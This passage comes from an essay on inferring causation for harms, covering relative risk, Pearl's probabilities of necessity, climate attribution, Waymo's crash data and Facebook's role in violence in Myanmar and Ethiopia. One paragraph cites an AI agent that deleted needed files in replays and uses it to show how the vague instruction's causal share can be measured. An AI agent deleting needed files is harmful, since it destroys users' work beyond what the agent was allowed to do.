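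Courts disagree about how strictly to apply an RR threshold of two. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York wrote that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires an RR above two, according to *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer*, a post on the defense lawyer's blog Schachtman Law. In a case cited by Green and colleagues, a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat an RR of 2 as a "password" that settles causation and weighed it with the other evidence.

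A claimant can also strengthen the case by ruling out other causes. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genes account for half of the ordinary cases. A claimant without those genes may need an RR of only a little over 1.5. Suppose half of the 200 deaths expected at the hospitals come from conditions that no doctor could have treated in time. If a family can rule those conditions out, 100 excess deaths and 100 expected ones remain, so the chance that the system was responsible rises from a third to a half.

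An average risk can hide large differences between people. An RR of about 1.5 could mean that 10% of patients face five times their usual risk and the rest face 1.1 times theirs. The system would be responsible for 80% of the deaths in the small group and about 9% of those in the larger group, so a family's case would depend on which group the patient belonged to. A study also applies only to people whose exposure resembles that of its subjects, so an estimate based on last year's version of the software may be useless after an update.

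Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, so they don't divide responsibility between causes either. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 or more. For a smoker who worked with asbestos, not smoking would have cut the multiple from 50 to 5, an attributable fraction of 90%. Avoiding asbestos would have cut it from 50 to 10, a fraction of 80%, which brings the total to 170%. If the hospital system is dangerous mainly when wards are overcrowded, the system and the overcrowding could each account for most of the same deaths.

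### Necessary and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl, who helped develop the Halpern–Pearl definition, distinguishes the probability of necessity (PN) from the probability of sufficiency (PS). With the vertical bar meaning "given that", they are:

- PN = P(no harm without the factor | the factor and the harm both occurred)
- PS = P(harm with the factor | neither the factor nor the harm occurred)

*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who fires a gun in an apparently deserted public place and hits a person a kilometer away. The probability that the shot was a necessary cause of the injury (PN) is close to 1, because the victim would have been unharmed without it. The probability that it was a sufficient cause (PS) is close to zero, because a shot from that distance would almost always miss.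 A court trying the shooter cares about PN. Hannart and colleagues argue that policymakers should usually care more about PS, because they want policies that reliably produce the intended result.

PN and PS can also differ greatly for the hospital system. If a million patients a year pass through the emergency departments and the system never saves anyone, PN is one third. PS, the chance that a patient who survived without the system would have died with it, is about one in 10,000.

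Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that PN equals the attributable fraction, 1 − 1/RR, if there is no confounding and the factor never prevents the harm in anyone. Under these assumptions, the 200 patients who would have died without the system also die with it, so the system must have caused the other 100 deaths.

The second assumption is false for a system that reorders a queue, because it moves some patients forward and some of them live as a result. Suppose it saves 50 of the 200 who would have died without it. For the total to reach 300, it must have caused 150 of the 300 deaths, so PN is one half. At the extreme, it could have saved all 200 and caused all 300 deaths, and the totals would be the same.

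Without confounding, then, the totals show only that PN lies between one third and 1. In general, its lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if RR is below 1. Its upper bound is the probability of avoiding the harm without the factor divided by the probability of suffering it with the factor, or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. Tian and Pearl call the doubling rule conservative because an RR above 2 guarantees a PN above 50%, but a lower RR doesn't rule one out. They are right, but this is of little use to the families, because showing that a probability lies between 33% and 100% doesn't show that it is more than 50%.

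Combining an experiment with records of what people chose to do can narrow the range, even when there is confounding. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who took a painkiller. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The manufacturer says this small difference shows the drug probably did not kill Mr. A. Based on the trial alone, the attributable fraction is only 12.5%.

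Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, half take the drug. Only 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users, because the terminally ill patients all avoid the drug. Combined with the trial results, these figures prove that the drug killed Mr. A. According to the trial, if none of 2,000 patients took the drug, 28 would die. But 28 already die among the 1,000 who choose not to take it, so without the drug, none of the other 1,000 would have died, including the 2 users who did.

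The general formula, before limiting the results to between 0 and 1, is:

(D − D₀) / E ≤ PN ≤ (1 − D₀ − S) / E

D is the overall death rate when people choose freely, and D₀ is the death rate if nobody took the drug, which the trial provides. E is the share of the whole population who took the drug and died, and S is the share who didn't take it and survived. In the lawsuit, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001, which is 1. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this result, and real data would usually leave a range of possible probabilities.

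A company that tests new versions of its software on randomly chosen users, and also records who uses it by choice, could have both experimental and observational data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how to narrow the range further using what researchers know about how the variables affect one another. But PN and PS leave out the steps between cause and effect, and Tian and Pearl accept that these measures are too crude for harms that develop in several stages. An investigator who can trace those steps, as the SEC did at Knight, should use them.

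### Excess deaths and hastened deaths

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to treating excess cases as the only caused cases, because a factor may bring forward a harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the hospital system causes 100 deaths that would not otherwise have occurred that year, and its delays also make 90 of the other 200 patients die a few weeks sooner. The yearly count rises by only 100, but the system changed when 190 people died. That is 63% of all the deaths, enough to satisfy a court that asks whether each patient would have died when she did without the system.

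The excess also depends on how long researchers follow people. It is 100 over a year but zero over a century, because by then everyone has died. According to Green and colleagues, epidemiological studies of most chronic diseases of adulthood can't distinguish new cases from those that would have occurred later anyway. If a factor hastens disease, relative risk understates the probability that it affected a given person.

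Greenland and Robins's objection is serious for the doubling rule because an RR of 1.5 can be consistent with a factor that harmed most of the people who died. Showing that it did harm most of them would require evidence about timing. The objection also raises a separate issue about damages, because someone who brings a death forward by three weeks normally owes less than someone who takes away thirty years of life. Under the European Commission's draft test, which concerns the harm "in its concrete form", all 190 deaths would count as caused by the system.

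### How climate scientists attribute a heat wave

Climate scientists have gone further than anyone else in applying these ideas to single disasters. They cannot compare many Earths with and without greenhouse gas emissions, so they simulate them. First they define the event, for example as a summer in which the average temperature across a region exceeds a threshold. They run a climate model many times under actual conditions and count how often the event occurs, which gives a probability p₁. Then they remove human emissions from the model, run it many times again and get a second probability, p₀. The fraction of attributable risk is:

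FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

This is the attributable fraction again, since p₁/p₀ is the relative risk. If 400 of 10,000 simulated summers pass the threshold with emissions and 100 of 10,000 without, the fraction is 75%. Hannart and colleagues credit the approach to Myles Allen's 2003 work and a 2005 paper by Stone and Allen.

Stott, Stone and Allen applied it in *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (2004). They concluded that human influence was very likely responsible for more than half the risk of European summers at least 1.6°C above normal. "Very likely" describes their confidence in that estimate, given the errors in the models and the limited number of simulations. The result means that human influence had very likely more than doubled the risk, which would satisfy the courts' rule for PN if the models are right.

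Hannart and colleagues connect this method to Pearl's theory. Researchers set the level of greenhouse gases in the simulation, so the simulated weather can't influence it and confounding isn't a problem. Hannart and colleagues also respond to a common objection, which they associate with the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, that any weather event has many causes and so nobody can say that emissions caused it. They trace the objection partly to the field's failure to define "cause". Under Pearl's definitions, several factors can each be necessary for the same heat wave. In the example with 10,000 summers, if emissions never prevent a hot summer, PN is 75% and PS is about 3%, which means emissions were probably necessary for the hot summer but far from enough to guarantee one.

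The fraction depends on how researchers define the event. Hannart and colleagues acknowledge that scientists often choose the index and threshold after the disaster, and that the choice is largely arbitrary. If a lower threshold were passed in 30% of summers with emissions and 20% without, the fraction would drop from 75% to 33%, although the real summer was just as hot. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) extends the method from single weather events to long-term climate changes, which avoids singling out one unusual season.

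More recent studies try to connect disasters to named companies. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Callahan and Mankin removed individual companies' emissions from a simulation, estimated how much extreme heat those emissions had added, and converted that heat into lost economic output. They estimated that heat due to Chevron's emissions cost the world economy between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. The range is wide partly because each step adds uncertainty. The link between heat and output comes from past economic data, so it is less secure than the physics of the climate model.

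This kind of evidence has become politically contentious in the United States. The new edition of the manual for judges, released on December 31, 2025, had more than 90 pages on climate science, including methods for attributing specific weather events, according to beSpacific's *FJC – Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence Censored*. The judiciary's research office removed the chapter in February after more than two dozen Republican-appointed attorneys general objected, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports. The National Academy of Sciences later took down its own copy. It said its review was about the process that produced the chapter, "not about the validity of climate science", according to Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges*. Judges can still hear such evidence, but the manual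 no longer gives them neutral guidance on it.

### What an AI equivalent would need

Researchers can't yet do the same for AI, mainly because they lack a trustworthy model of what would have happened without the system. Climate models rest on well-tested physics, and researchers can check them against decades of weather records. Nobody has a comparable model of how a market behaves or how ethnic violence spreads. A simulated society, like a simulated flash crash, would be only as reliable as the researchers' assumptions about behavior.

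Researchers would also need to define the event before counting, and to know how often it happened before anyone used the AI. Hospitals count deaths, so researchers could estimate the death rate before the queueing system was in use. But few organizations kept good counts of convincing voice fraud or automated blackmail before AI made them easier. Developers would also have to disclose who used which version and when, because a study that mixed a dangerous version with its harmless successor would underestimate the risk of the first and overestimate the risk of the second.

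Confounding is also harder to avoid than in a climate simulation. A single hot day doesn't change carbon dioxide levels, but companies often adopt automated systems because something is already going wrong. Introducing a system at randomly chosen hospitals first would largely solve this. Where that is impossible, researchers can sometimes use an accidental delay or outage instead, provided it was unrelated to the risk of harm. Researchers studying social media and violence have looked for such events.

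AI agents are the exception, because replaying them can measure both probabilities directly. The agent in the earlier example deleted needed files in 30% of replays with the vague instruction and 12% with the clear one. The relative risk is 2.5 and the attributable fraction is 1 − 12/30, or 60%. Because the investigator chose the instruction, there is no confounding, and 60% is the lower bound for the probability that the vague wording was necessary for the original deletion. That seems to meet the civil standard. But with 100 replays of each kind, the 95% interval for the fraction runs from about 26% to 78%, so a careful court would want more replays.

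### Gross and net counts

A factor can lower the overall risk and still cause harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles through June 2026 and estimates 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver, that is 841 fewer crashes. Waymo's cars still had about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that average human drivers would have had.

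The comparison relies on some estimates. Waymo assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, and raised the human figure to account for them. Without this adjustment the reduction would be about 74%. However, even without adjusting for underreporting, Waymo finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted only crashes serious enough for a police report and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

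Whether the AI caused the 18 crashes depends on the baseline.

| Compared with | Crashes the AI caused | Crashes the AI prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody making the trip | Nearly all 18 | Very few |
| A faultless automated driver | Those of the 18 that such a driver would have avoided | None |
| Average human drivers on the same streets | Between 0 and 18 | Between 82 and 100 |

In the first row, the AI caused 18 crashes in the widest sense, which is that they would not have happened if the cars had stayed in the garage. This includes crashes in which another driver ran a red light, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Almost half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the figures don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind. The question in the second row is closer to what a court or an accident investigator would want to know, and answering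 it requires examining each crash.

The last row gives ranges because the 82% is a net figure. If a human driver would have had the same 18 crashes, the AI caused none and prevented 82. If a human would have avoided all 18, for instance because the software makes mistakes that people don't, the AI caused 18 new crashes and prevented all 100 of the original crashes. Crash rates alone can't show which case is closer to the truth. In Tian and Pearl's terms, RR is 0.18, so the lower bound for PN is zero and the upper bound is 1.

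In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person per crash. This is a reasonable estimate of the net benefit, but "at least" is too strong because the number depends on an estimated human crash rate. Nobody can identify the people who avoided injury, but those hurt in the 18 crashes can identify themselves in court. If one of them sues over a software error, the injuries that other people avoided do not make the error any less of a cause.

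The net change in crashes also depends on what the cars replace. If 100 driverless miles replace 100 miles driven by average drivers, injury crashes fall by 82%, but the same miles add crashes if the passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. At Waymo's current rate, the cars reduce injury crashes if more than 18 of every 100 miles they drive, including empty trips between passengers, replace miles driven by an average human. This seems likely for a taxi service, but the crash rate alone doesn't prove it. Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it argues that its service could increase crashes overall only by raising total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic.

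Forecasters can get very different answers depending on which count they use. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, a question on a play-money betting site, requires an authority or major news outlet to name an AI system as a primary cause. The deaths must come from a single incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents, yet the question's creator has said that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could accumulate toward the total, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. On that gross count, the answer could be yes even if human drivers would have killed several thousand people on the same journeys.

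## Violence spread by recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm decides which posts each user sees and in what order, usually by predicting which ones that user will click on, share or comment on. It can injure people only indirectly, through what other people do. For a recommended post to lead to a killing, someone has to write it, others have to read it, and at least one person has to decide to attack or to help with an attack others have planned. Any of these people could have chosen differently, and few of them leave a record of their reasons.

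### Four candidate causes

The claim that Facebook caused ethnic violence can refer to four different things, each with its own counterfactual.

| Candidate cause | Change imagined |
|---|---|
| Hateful content | Nobody writes the posts |
| The platform's existence | People have no access to Facebook and rely on other media |
| The ranking algorithm | Facebook shows the same posts in order of time, or ranks hateful ones lower |
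| Failure to moderate | Facebook removes the posts soon after they appear |

Suppose a man attacks his neighbor after reading a false accusation in a group that Facebook suggested he join. He would not have attacked if nobody had written the accusation, if he had not had Facebook, if Facebook had not suggested the group, or if a moderator had deleted the post. All four factors therefore pass the but-for test. If his cousin had sent him the post in a private message instead, the recommendation algorithm would fail the test, but the other three factors would still pass. Evidence against the algorithm therefore has to show how people came to see a post, which can't be determined from the post alone.

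### Three investigations of Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Three investigations have examined Facebook's part in the violence, and their claims differ.

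In August 2018, an independent fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported to the UN Human Rights Council that the role of social media was "significant". It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The passage on Facebook discusses the content, the platform and its moderation, but does not mention ranking. The mission did not claim to know how much violence had resulted, writing that this "must be independently and thoroughly examined". It regretted that Facebook could not provide country-specific data on the spread of hate speech.

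The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had used stronger language that March. Time quotes him as saying that social media had a "determining role" and had "substantively contributed" to the level of conflict. The written report, which came five months later, better reflects what the mission as a whole was willing to conclude.

Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment by BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that kept editorial control, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BBC News' *Facebook admits it was used to ‘incite offline violence’ in Myanmar* (2018) reports that BSR concluded the platform had created an "enabling environment" for human rights abuse. BSR's summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), attributes the incitement to a minority of users and stresses the weak rule of law.

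In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) acknowledged on Facebook's behalf that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to "incite offline violence". Many news outlets treated this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on an international law blog, argues that BSR's findings present a different picture. Warofka admitted a failure to moderate, but not that the ranking algorithm was at fault or that better moderation would have prevented any particular killing.

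Of the three, only Amnesty International makes the algorithms its main focus. It concludes that they "directly contributed to harm" by amplifying hatred of the Rohingya, but "indirectly contributed to real-world violence" by enabling, facilitating and incentivizing the army's actions. It also argues that the large volume of hateful posts "substantially increased the risk" of mass violence, a claim about relative risk that it does not quantify.

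Much of the evidence on Facebook's ranking comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. A former colleague of hers wrote in August 2019 that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were "a significant part of why" hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. Internal research in 2016 had concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that this research looked at political groups in Germany, and that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups.

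Employees had the data and no obvious reason to exaggerate their employer's faults, so the documents are good evidence of a general tendency. They are much weaker evidence about Myanmar in 2017. Some people would have found the groups through friends or by searching, so the 64% is not the share of members the groups would have lost without the tools.

Activists in Myanmar persuaded Facebook to offer peace stickers that users could attach to hateful posts in protest. One of the activists told Amnesty International that the algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has published figures on how many more people saw the posts.

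Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Amnesty International that its investments in Myanmar "in response to the events in 2017 have been significant". It declined to discuss earlier years, citing litigation, and so has neither accepted nor rebutted the claim about ranking. Facebook (2018) later updated its statement on the BSR assessment to say that it had begun giving UN investigators data preserved in 2018. If the data show how each user reached a post, investigators could separate the algorithm's contribution from that of people who shared posts by hand.

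Poor moderation can be shown without such records. In mid-2014, Facebook's only Burmese-speaking moderator assigned to Myanmar worked in Dublin. Activists repeatedly warned the company between 2012 and 2017, some of them in person at its California headquarters. It is harder to say what a serious effort would have achieved. By an estimate in an internal document from 2019, Facebook acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Human Rights Myanmar, which has since assessed 232 hateful Facebook posts, warns that reduced moderation could bring back the hatred that made the atrocities possible.

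### Whether the army needed Facebook

The UN mission's account of the killings is the strongest reason to doubt that Facebook was necessary for the campaign as a whole. The army led the operations, and soldiers act on orders rather than on Facebook posts. The army had used scorched-earth tactics against civilians since the 1960s. Its commander described the operations as the "unfinished job" of solving a long-standing problem. Amnesty International quotes a Facebook post in which he denied that Myanmar had any Rohingya, but he wrote it on September 1, 2017, after the operations had begun.

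Facebook could still have contributed in two ways. Civilians joined some of the attacks, mostly by looting and burning but also by killing, and hateful posts may have made them more willing. The mission found that the army had organized these civilians too, so the posts could have been necessary for some deaths but not for the campaign. The posts may also have persuaded the generals that the public would accept or welcome an attack. That could have affected the whole campaign, but showing this would require evidence of what the generals expected and whether that influenced them.

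The July 2014 riots in Mandalay had a much shorter chain of causes. A viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl, deadly violence between Buddhists and Muslims followed, and the government temporarily blocked Facebook. The false accusation is a strong candidate for the trigger. The ranking algorithm's role is less clear, because a post can also go viral when people send it to one another.

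### Ethiopia and the murder of Meareg Amare

The best-known allegation from Ethiopia concerns the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, during the war that began in the Tigray region in November 2020. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a viral Facebook post that accused him of links with the Tigrayan party fighting the government. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On November 3, 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him.

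*Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that other posts gave his department and home address. Such details are more useful to a killer than general abuse of an ethnic group, and the timing is consistent with the posts having contributed to his death. But the men followed him from his workplace, where many people knew him, so they may not have needed the address. If they came from the area, they could also have learned that he was Tigrayan without Facebook. The accusation was probably the most important part of the posts.

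His son, Abrham Meareg, is suing Meta in Kenya with the support of Foxglove, a nonprofit. They say that for weeks Facebook's algorithm actively promoted posts calling for the murder, according to *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026). To test this, someone would have to identify the attackers and find out how they first saw the accusation. Abrham Meareg also says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that it did nothing. This claim about moderation depends less on Meta's records. If Facebook had removed the posts in the first few days, fewer people would have seen them before the murder, though copies might still have circulated.

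Gathimba argues in an opinion piece that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts in Ethiopia because removals would have hurt its measure of user engagement. If so, the same commercial target shaped both the ranking and the moderation, and their failures were not independent. Meta has publicly claimed to invest heavily in moderation and to work with local experts, but some of its Ethiopian partners say it responded complacently when they reported dangerous posts.

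### Studies of access to a platform

Economists have found better evidence of causation in countries that record individual hate crimes. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, to measure how heated the subject was each week. They also measured how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities used the page. In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks rose more in municipalities where more people used the page.

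That pattern alone doesn't show that Facebook caused the attacks, since places with many AfD supporters may react more strongly to the same news whether or not they read it on Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, and found that the additional attacks in heavy-use places largely disappeared during them. There is no reason to expect technical faults to coincide with lulls in hostility to refugees, so this comes close to a randomized experiment. It doesn't show whether an outage prevents attacks or only postpones some of them until the connection returns.

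In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Müller and Schwarz studied anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties where the festival's followers joined Twitter that month still had more users years later. Müller and Schwarz compared these counties with others where the festival's followers had joined slightly earlier, to separate the effect of Twitter from the effects of other traits shared by places that follow the festival. A one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use was associated with a 38% larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015.

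*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar accident in Russia. The founder of the social network VK had studied in Saint Petersburg, and his fellow students helped spread it to their home cities. Cities that gained more users this way had more ethnic hate crimes, but only if nationalist feeling was strong before VK existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people organize as well as persuading them. VK fits the NESS test well, as a necessary part of a set of conditions that also included existing hostility.

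All three studies compare more access to a platform with less, so they do not isolate the effect of ranking. An outage removes the hateful posts, the private messages, the groups and the ranking algorithm all at once. Suppose a town has 10 attacks a year without Facebook and 18 with it. If showing posts in chronological order would reduce the 18 to 11, ranking accounts for 7 of the 8 additional attacks. If the number would stay at 18, ranking accounts for none. A study of outages would find the same 8 additional attacks in either case.

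The American study includes a period when ranking could not have mattered much, because Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until early 2016, more than six months after Trump's campaign began. A platform can spread hostility without an engagement algorithm if users follow hostile accounts and repost what they read.

### Experiments that change only the ranking

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order. They spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy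 sources. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

A companion experiment reduced the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had chosen in advance.

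The study may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of misinformation. Facebook had nothing like those measures in Myanmar in 2017.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that did not need a company's cooperation. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for 10 days during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these up or down. Feelings toward the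 opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of the posts and colder when they saw more.

The results are compatible with the 2020 studies because a chronological feed still contains whatever hostile posts a user's contacts write, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted those posts directly.

A newer experiment suggests that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved toward more conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterward. An experiment that removes ranking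 from people who have had it for years, as the 2020 study did, could therefore miss a lasting effect. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between parties.

### From attitudes to attacks

None of these experiments measured violence, and it is hard to estimate numbers of attacks from their results. Very few people commit hate crimes, so a small change in the average attitude might accompany a large change in violence or none.

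Suppose hostility follows a bell curve, and only people more than four standard deviations above the average, about 3.2 in every 100,000, ever attack anyone. If a ranking algorithm makes everyone more hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation, the number rises to about 4.8, an increase of roughly half. An experiment with 1,256 participants would probably include none of these people. But the most hostile people may already seek out hateful posts themselves, so a change in ranking might not affect them, even if the average shift were the same.

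The experiments also change participants' feeds while everyone else's stay the same. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts by friends who got their opinions from ranked feeds and by politicians who have learned that anger gets attention. If the algorithm mainly influences what people write, or helps a crowd to form, changing a few thousand feeds will miss most of its effect. A better test would give whole towns different rankings and count the attacks in each, treating each town as one observation. Giving some towns the more dangerous ranking would be unethical, but a platform could introduce a safer one in randomly chosen towns first.

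There is more direct evidence on moderation. Germany's NetzDG law threatened large platforms with fines if they failed to remove illegal hateful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use in an area. The effect is small, but Germany has effective police and courts, and the effect in Myanmar could have been very different. Still, the study measures violence, and the law changed moderation rather than access.

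### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have dismissed the main lawsuits over recommendations and violence without deciding how much the algorithms contributed. One reason is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post.

The US Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* unanimously in 2023 without relying on that law. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted the group, partly by recommending its content. The court described the algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they matched any kind of post with users likely to look at it. It found that the companies' services were not closely enough connected to the attack, and it saw no sign that the companies had knowingly taken part. Knowing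 participation is a separate question from causation, since an algorithm that treats all content alike can still help a recruiter find recruits.

In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman. A federal appeals court ruled against her under Section 230 in February 2025, comparing the algorithm to a newspaper editor who chooses what to put on the front page. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal that October. Section 230 protected Facebook whether or not its algorithm had radicalized the gunman.

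*Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) comes closest to a ruling on causation. In May 2022, a teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the social media companies he had used, arguing that addictive design and recommendation algorithms had isolated and radicalized him. An intermediate court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed the claims in July 2025, mainly under Section 230. The majority added that nobody could plausibly allege he would have committed the murders if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos instead.

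This is a sound counterfactual argument that the racist content was necessary, but it does not show that the algorithm or the addictive features were unnecessary. To show that, one would have to ask whether the gunman would still have seen enough of the same racist videos on a platform that neither recommended them nor kept him awake watching. The two dissenting judges thought the families should have a chance to prove that the design mattered. They quoted the gunman's description of himself as "a literal addict to my phone".

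New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo shooting lawsuits on November 23, 2026, by four votes to three. It relied on Section 230 only for services such as Discord and Twitch, for which the complaints had not specified any addictive features. For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit it relied on proximate cause, holding that the gunman's acts were "so extraordinary" that they broke the legal chain of causation between the platforms' design and the harm. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority limited this holding to cases in which the design harmed the attacker and the attacker then harmed the claimants, so users who say a platform injured them directly can still sue.

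Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed that the families had properly alleged addictive design. She joined the majority because the gunman had planned the attack at length and the platforms could not reasonably have foreseen it. She also warned that liability "would sweep broadly" if it could rest on a correlation between social media use and a type of violent act. Suppose a platform triples a user's chance of committing mass murder, from one in 10 million to three in 10 million. If it never prevents such a murder, the probability of necessity for a murder by a user is two thirds, which is above the civil standard. Yet nobody could have predicted that any particular user would kill, so Halligan's objection about foreseeability would remain even if the statistics were perfect.

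The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, which defends free speech, sought a middle position on Section 230. It argued that platforms should lose protection only if their algorithms contribute to something illegal through more than "mere amplification". That may be a reasonable way to protect publishing, but it excludes the main causal claim about Myanmar, that the algorithms amplified hatred. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the lawyer for one victim's family said they were considering their options.

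### The case in Kenya

The Kenyan case has avoided some of these obstacles but has moved slowly. Abrham Meareg filed it in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organization, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who had been falsely accused on Facebook of working for the Tigrayan party. Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service required users to sue in the United States. The High Court refused to strike out the case because moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook content when it was filed.

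The court has not yet heard the main claims. Gathimba reports that it was due to hear arguments on November 12, 2026, over whether the claimants could add new evidence. Section 230 is an American law, so a Kenyan court that reached the main claims would have more reason to ask how the algorithm treated the posts about Meareg Amare. It could also ask Meta for the distribution records that neither the UN mission nor Amnesty International had.

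### What the evidence supports

The answer for each candidate cause depends on whether the question concerns violence in general, the campaign in Myanmar or one man's death.

| Candidate cause | Violence in general | The 2017 campaign in Myanmar | The murder of Meareg Amare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | Contributes | Probably necessary for some civilian attacks, unclear for the campaign | Probably necessary |
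| The platform's existence | Increases hate crime where hostility already exists | Probably raised the risk, by an unknown amount | Plausibly necessary |
| The ranking algorithm | Changes what people see and sometimes their attitudes, with no measured effect on violence | Probably spread hatred further, with an unknown effect on the killings | Unknown without Meta's records |
| Failure to moderate | Probably contributes a little, on the German evidence | Clear failure, unknown effect | Plausibly necessary, if Facebook ignored early reports |

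The case against the ranking algorithm is the weakest of the four, although it attracts the most attention. It is weak partly because only the companies have the data needed to test it, so the lack of proof is poor evidence that ranking is harmless. Amnesty International's claim that the algorithms amplified hatred in Myanmar is credible. It may also be true that fewer Rohingya would have died if Facebook had shown the same posts in chronological order, but nobody has yet produced evidence that could establish this stronger claim.

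## When a cause is close enough to count in law

After the but-for test, courts consider proximate cause, which decided part of the Buffalo shooting case. Judges ask how foreseeable the harm was, whether it came from the danger that made the conduct wrong, and whether someone else's later act was independent enough to break the chain of causation.

### Which harms belong to a wrong

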